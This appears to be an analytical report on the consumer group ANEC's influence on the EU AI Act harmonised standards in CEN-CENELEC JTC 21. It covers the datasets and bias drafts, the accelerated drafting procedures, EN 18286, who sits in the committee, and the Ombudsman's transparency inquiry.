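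By late 2025, Part 1 of the series covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. ANEC submitted comments and "reconsideration requests" on Part 1. In JTC 21, the editor of a draft collects comments from experts and circulates a proposed answer to each. An expert who disagrees with an answer can file a reconsideration request, which the group then discusses at a meeting. To take an invented example, if the editor rejected an ANEC proposal that logs record every time a person overrules the system, ANEC could file a request to have the group discuss it.

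The deadlines were short. The editor's answers on Part 1 came out in December, experts had until 4 January 2026 to object, and the group reviewed the requests on 7 and 9 January. For Part 2, the deadline was 27 January and the review began the next day. ANEC also commented on a working draft of Part 2. ETUC reports that the group then prepared final versions of both parts for the Commission, but does not say which requests succeeded.

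The committee later divided the series further. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a Serbian catalogue entry, shows that it moved transparency and human oversight to a new Part 3 in March 2026. By July, logging, transparency and human oversight each had their own part, and in August DIN opened projects for accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5. These changes make ANEC's influence harder to trace, because its January comments on "Part 2" concern what are now Parts 4 and 5, and its requests on "Part 1" may affect three separate drafts.

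### Datasets and bias

ANEC's public record has the least detail on the subjects that most concerned it in principle. ANEC mentions no comment on the text of prEN 18284 (datasets) or prEN 18283 (bias) in either its 2026 list or the summary of its digital work. It belongs to Working Group 3, which drafts both, so its experts may have discussed them in meetings.

Providers would use prEN 18284 to measure the quality of their training, validation and test data, including how representative, relevant, complete and correct the data are. prEN 18283 contains concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias from the data or the algorithm's design. The working group spent three days on the two drafts in Delft in January 2026 and aimed to send them to the Commission by 15 June.

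The scope of the bias draft could matter a great deal to consumers. The draft's German catalogue entry, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the subject as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". ETUC describes it as bias that the provider or deployer does not intend. In the loan example, a bank might specify that people who would repay should have equal approval rates in both groups. It could then accept the gap between 50 and 25 per cent in overall approvals rather than treat it as unwanted bias.

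The scope also places the work within the AI Act, so a provider could not make unlawful discrimination acceptable by writing it into a specification. But where the law leaves a choice between fairness measures, the wording seems to let companies choose, while ANEC wants legislators to decide.

### Faster drafting and fewer chances to comment

In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional package of measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two main changes.

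The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts "for information and final comments". This arrangement weakens ANEC's position at the stage where it normally has the most influence, unless one of its experts joins the small group.

The second change can delay the handling of enquiry comments. The committee would normally deal with every comment before publication. Under the package, if the enquiry vote is positive and the committee skips the formal vote, it leaves the comments for the next version of the standard. ANEC can still comment on the draft, but its comments then cannot improve the first edition, and it also loses its second Opinion.

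CEN-CENELEC argues that the process remains open because every draft still goes through a full public enquiry and JTC 21 will start preparing the next version immediately after publication. The standards were already very late, and the Commission supported the measures at JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025. It blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, whereas ANEC had also pointed to poor management. Postponing comments is a problem because providers will design their compliance procedures around the first edition, and some will resist changing them when the second appears.

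CEN-CENELEC says it took the decision "in consultation with" the Annex III organisations, but it does not report what ANEC or the others said, or whether they agreed.

The package also reduced the value of a checklist that ANEC had just developed. On 3 October 2025, less than two weeks before the boards met, ANEC held a training session for civil society on fundamental rights and the AI Act standards. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* says that the same project produced the checklist, which is for verifying whether the standards comply with fundamental rights. ANEC intended civil society groups to use it when commenting at enquiry. Under the new procedure, a group that uses the checklist to find a gap in a draft may have to wait for the second edition to close it, unless enough national members vote against the draft.

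### EN 18286, the first standard to be cited

The enquiry on the draft quality management standard closed in January 2026, and the draft failed on both the number of countries in favour and their share of the population. The committee received 1,288 comments and scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to examine the requests for reconsideration. Because the vote was negative, the committee could not put these comments off until the next edition by using the shortcut in the October package, which applies only after a positive enquiry.

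EN 18286 sets out how a provider should define, run and maintain a quality management system for its AI systems in any sector. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that "quality" here means compliance. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. A provider who follows it is now presumed to meet the Article 17 requirements that the standard covers.

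CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing "from the beginning" and with calling for clear requirements that strengthen consumer protection and accountability. ANEC published draft comments in June 2025 and commented on the change of scope in early 2026. This is good evidence that ANEC participated, but CEN-CENELEC does not name a clause that ANEC proposed or changed.

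The content of the standard does not show whether ANEC influenced it either. CEN-CENELEC says the standard addresses risk management and human oversight, on which ANEC had asked for stronger language. But the Act requires providers to deal with both, so a standard supporting it would probably have covered them anyway. Any improvement may also have come from the failed vote, since national members could block the draft and ANEC could not. Members of ANEC's task force could have influenced that vote through their national committees, but there is no public evidence that they did.

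To show that ANEC changed a clause, someone would need to compare its comments with the committee's answers and with the clause's wording before and after the comments. The committee's files should contain the answers, at least for the enquiry stage.

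## Does a seat without a vote protect consumers?

ANEC could protect consumers even if no clause can be traced to its influence, for instance by persuading a working group to drop a weak proposal before anybody writes it down. How often it can do this depends on who else takes part and on what the Commission does with the result, and the Commission and its critics disagree about both.

### The Commission, its critics and ANEC

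In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission argued that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. Consumers have reason to take this argument seriously too. People who have never run a live system may ask for logs that nobody can store or interpret. Providers can comply with the AI Act by other means, so they could ignore a standard they found unworkable.

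The Commission also relies on several checks. ANEC has experts in every working group, and other civil society groups take part, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Equinet, the network of national equality bodies. Seven Commission officials follow the committee as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is put into practice. The public can comment on draft standards at the enquiry stage, and the Commission assesses each standard before citing it.

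Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, argues that private bodies are working behind closed doors to write rules with legal force, and that a few large companies dominate the work. *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, a paper by the digital rights network EDRi on the AI Act proposal, describes the standards bodies as "private, bureaucratic organisations" that shut out people without the money to learn their procedures. The critics' strongest point is that Commission officials can watch the committee reject an option, while the people it would have protected cannot find out it was proposed.

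Gornet and Maxwell (2024) argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that no technical standard can certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend on the context and a court has to judge them. If they are right, a better-balanced committee would not solve this problem, though they still think standards can encourage good practice. A rejected loan applicant keeps some protection under discrimination law, because following a cited standard creates a presumption of conformity only with the AI Act's requirements.

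ANEC shares much of this criticism. It co-wrote the EDRi paper with EDRi and the European Disability Forum. The three organisations wanted standards limited to technical matters and better representation for the groups affected, but they did not call for a boycott. If ANEC withdrew, CEN and CENELEC would still write the standards.

By staying, however, ANEC helps the Commission defend a process that ANEC considers unbalanced. The Commission cited ANEC as evidence of inclusiveness in its 2025 answers to the Observatory and its 2026 reply to the Ombudsman. ANEC can publish its objections, but the confidentiality rules limit what it can reveal about a draft.

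### Who sits in the committee

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (8 January 2025) quotes the Observatory's finding that more than half of the 143 JTC 21 participants it had identified came from companies or consultancies. Academics made up 16 per cent (about 23 people) and civil society 9 per cent (about 13). The Commission replied that the committee had more than 200 registered experts, but acknowledged that industry was in the majority.

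JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not say how many people answered or give each group's share, and the results are on a CEN-CENELEC platform that requires a login.

Both figures could be accurate. The Observatory's count left out more than 57 registered experts. If the committee had exactly 200 members and 72 of the 143 it counted came from business, the smallest possible majority, the business share of the whole committee could be from 36 to nearly 65 per cent, depending on who the other 57 were.

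Response rates and the treatment of consultants can also reverse the result, as in this invented committee.

| Group (invented figures) | All experts | Experts who answer a questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Company employees | 90 | 30 |
| Consultants | 20 | 10 |
| Civil society, public authorities and academics | 90 | 50 |
| Total | 200 | 90 |

Business makes up 55 per cent of all 200 people if consultants are counted with companies, and 45 per cent if they are counted as independents. Among the 90 questionnaire responses, business is in the minority even when consultants are counted with it, because 50 responses (56 per cent) came from civil society, public authorities and academics. People who care about inclusiveness may well be more willing to answer a questionnaire about it.

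The Observatory grouped consultancies with companies, while the questionnaire had a separate "independents" group that may include self-employed consultants. Neither choice is obviously right, because a consultant may be working for a large AI company or may have no client with an interest in the standard. The Observatory therefore wants consultants to disclose their clients.

In 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry had the majority. This deserves some weight because Commission officials attend the meetings, but it was probably an impression, not a count. The Commission later explained that the official list shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

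It is therefore uncertain whether business has a majority, but there is stronger evidence that civil society is a small minority. For civil society to make up a third of a 200-member committee, about 54 of the 57 experts missing from the Observatory's count would have to belong to it. That is hard to believe, since advocacy groups usually publicise their work. The questionnaire results are consistent with this, because the majority they show includes public authorities and academics, who do not necessarily speak for consumers.

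### Time, money and teams

A head count also gives equal weight to an expert who attends every meeting and one who rarely has time. For *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, her doctoral thesis at Télécom Paris, Gornet (2025) interviewed JTC 21 experts about their experience of drafting and negotiating. She also analysed 436 AI ethics charters and studied how charters, legislation and standards fit together.

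She found that large companies can usually afford to have their experts work in teams. Academics and civil society experts were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money for standardisation work.

Interviews are a good way to learn how a lack of money limits participation, since minutes would not show which meetings somebody skipped because of it. They are less useful for showing whether a shortage of resources changed a particular clause, and people who lost an argument may blame their resources when their proposal was weak. But JTC 21's short deadlines for objecting to an editor's answers give teams a clear advantage, because a company team can divide the answers among its members, while a lone consumer expert has to choose which ones to read closely.

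Gornet also found that the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many of the technical specialists, who were under pressure to deliver good standards on time. ANEC may gain some influence if its representatives can explain to them what a right requires in practice. However, she concluded that standards bodies avoid hard value choices by keeping their texts general, and she warned that the AI trustworthiness framework might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. ANEC wants precise instructions, so a general text would be a poor result for it even if nobody had voted against its proposals. Gornet last updated the thesis in March 2025, before the committee divided that framework into five parts, and the current drafts may be more specific.

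The Commission's evidence on funding is mixed. Its reply to the Ombudsman cited its 2025 evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012, which found that EU funding for the Annex III organisations grew between 2015 and 2023 and mostly offsets their costs. The evaluation also identified long procedures, the cost of participating and a lack of skills as obstacles, which fits what Gornet heard. ANEC says its own EU funding is lower in real terms than in 2007. Both can be true, because the claims cover different periods and only ANEC's refers to a single organisation. Even if a grant covers the cost of ANEC's present work, it does not pay for a team like a large company's.

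### When ANEC objects and the members approve

EN 18031, a set of three cybersecurity standards for radio equipment, is the best-documented test of an unfavourable Opinion. The national members approved the standards over ANEC's objections, but the Commission's assessor made similar criticisms, and the Commission cited the standards with restrictions in January 2025.

The restrictions matter to consumers. A product that lets users go without a password gets no presumption of conformity on that point. The Commission also restricted the standard for toys and childcare products where the standard does not ensure that parents can control access. It found the criteria for secure updates insufficient for equipment that handles money. A manufacturer affected by a restriction must take its product to an outside assessor instead of relying on its own checks. The password restriction addresses a concern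 similar to ANEC's, which was that the drafts left manufacturers too much freedom.

ANEC therefore agreed with the people who had the power to act, but this does not prove that it persuaded them. The assessors worked from a checklist that CEN and CENELEC had agreed with the Commission. It includes whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether the tests are reproducible. ANEC had objected that the requirements were too high-level and the test method unclear, but a competent assessor could have found both faults without reading ANEC's Opinion.

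Negative assessments had also been common in earlier years, so an assessor was likely to criticise a draft whatever ANEC thought of it. The assessment would be better evidence of ANEC's influence if the assessor had cited ANEC or repeated an unusual objection that only ANEC had made.

Voters could see ANEC's Opinion during the failed enquiry in 2023, and it may have persuaded some of them, but national members also had their own engineers who could spot an unclear test. The approval in 2024, with ANEC still opposed, shows that an Opinion cannot stop a standard that enough members want.

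A vote might not have helped ANEC much. It would have had one vote alongside those of 34 national members. The Commission's observers in JTC 21 have no vote, yet the drafting team extensively rewrote the cybersecurity draft after the Commission reviewed it, because the Commission decides whether to cite the standard. Small Business Standards, another Annex III organisation without a vote, convenes Working Group 2. A convenor leads the group's discussions and can influence a text far more than a single vote can, though small firms and consumers do not always want the same things.

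ANEC's most promising route is probably to convince the Commission early. This is easier with the AI standards than it was with EN 18031, because the Commission's officials attend the same meetings as ANEC's experts and now assess the drafts before enquiry. But this route makes ANEC dependent on the Commission's agreement. When the two disagree, as they did on whether standards should deal with bias at all, ANEC has no comparable ally.

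### How open the process has to be

Two rulings of the Court of Justice of the EU explain why the committee's secrecy became a legal dispute. In James Elliott Construction (2016), an Irish builder sued the supplier of crushed stone that had damaged a building. The stone's quality was judged against a harmonised standard, so the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret that standard. The Court said it could, because a harmonised standard has legal effects and forms part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it. It also held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

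In the second case, the non-profit organisations Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in March 2024. It held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards, because they formed part of EU law and the public must have free access to the law. ANEC and BEUC have cited the standards' status as part of EU law to argue that the EU should not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies.

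Corporate Europe Observatory wanted to apply this reasoning to the drafting of standards. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission replied that it had no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. By then the Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions.

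In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter of 26 September 2025 that opened the inquiry, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho put thirteen questions to the Commission. In January 2025 the Commission had told the Observatory that it was "not responsible" for what CEN and CENELEC produce or for how they work, a statement she found hard to reconcile with the case law. The Commission replied that the quotation was incomplete, but it now accepted its responsibility for detailed monitoring and for assessing the final drafts.

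The European Commission conceded nothing on access to documents, arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the 2024 ruling does not apply to drafts, minutes or agendas. It added that it must refuse access to them because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies involved in the work. When participants use information from a meeting, the code of conduct also forbids them to reveal who else was there or whom those people represent without prior consent, unless the official minutes already include this information.

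Anjinho noted in the European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had ruled on finished standards and taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. The Commission can fairly say that the ruling gives no right to these documents, but the ruling does not exclude one either. The commercial argument for withholding documents is also stronger for some than for others. CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, so a leaked draft could compete with the final product, but it is harder to see how a list of the experts' employers could.

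The Observatory proposed using the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which cover balanced membership, conflicts of interest and transparency. The Commission objected that experts in those groups must declare no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but JTC 21 could publish its experts' affiliations without excluding anyone. The Commission's only response on this point was that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

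The Commission and CEN-CENELEC also point out that the process is not completely closed. Anybody can comment on a draft at enquiry or apply to join a national standards body, though Gornet and Maxwell note that membership generally costs money. JTC 21 also has a public website and an inclusiveness newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Readers can learn from these what the committee is working on, but not how it chose between competing proposals.

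Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested several ways to do so. The headline of the European Ombudsman's announcement two days later was about this request rather than the finding in the Commission's favour.

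The decision supports the Commission's claim that it checks the standards. It is weaker evidence that consumers are well protected, because Anjinho examined the Commission's conduct, not whether a particular standard was good enough or whether ANEC could compete with large companies. She has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies, and her suggestions do not bind the Commission.

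The Commission's proposal for a new standardisation regulation includes published lists of participants, which would partly answer the criticism. If the lists included employers and consultants' clients, they could settle the argument over who sits in JTC 21. Consumers would still need access to the comments and the editor's answers to learn what ANEC asked for or why the committee refused.
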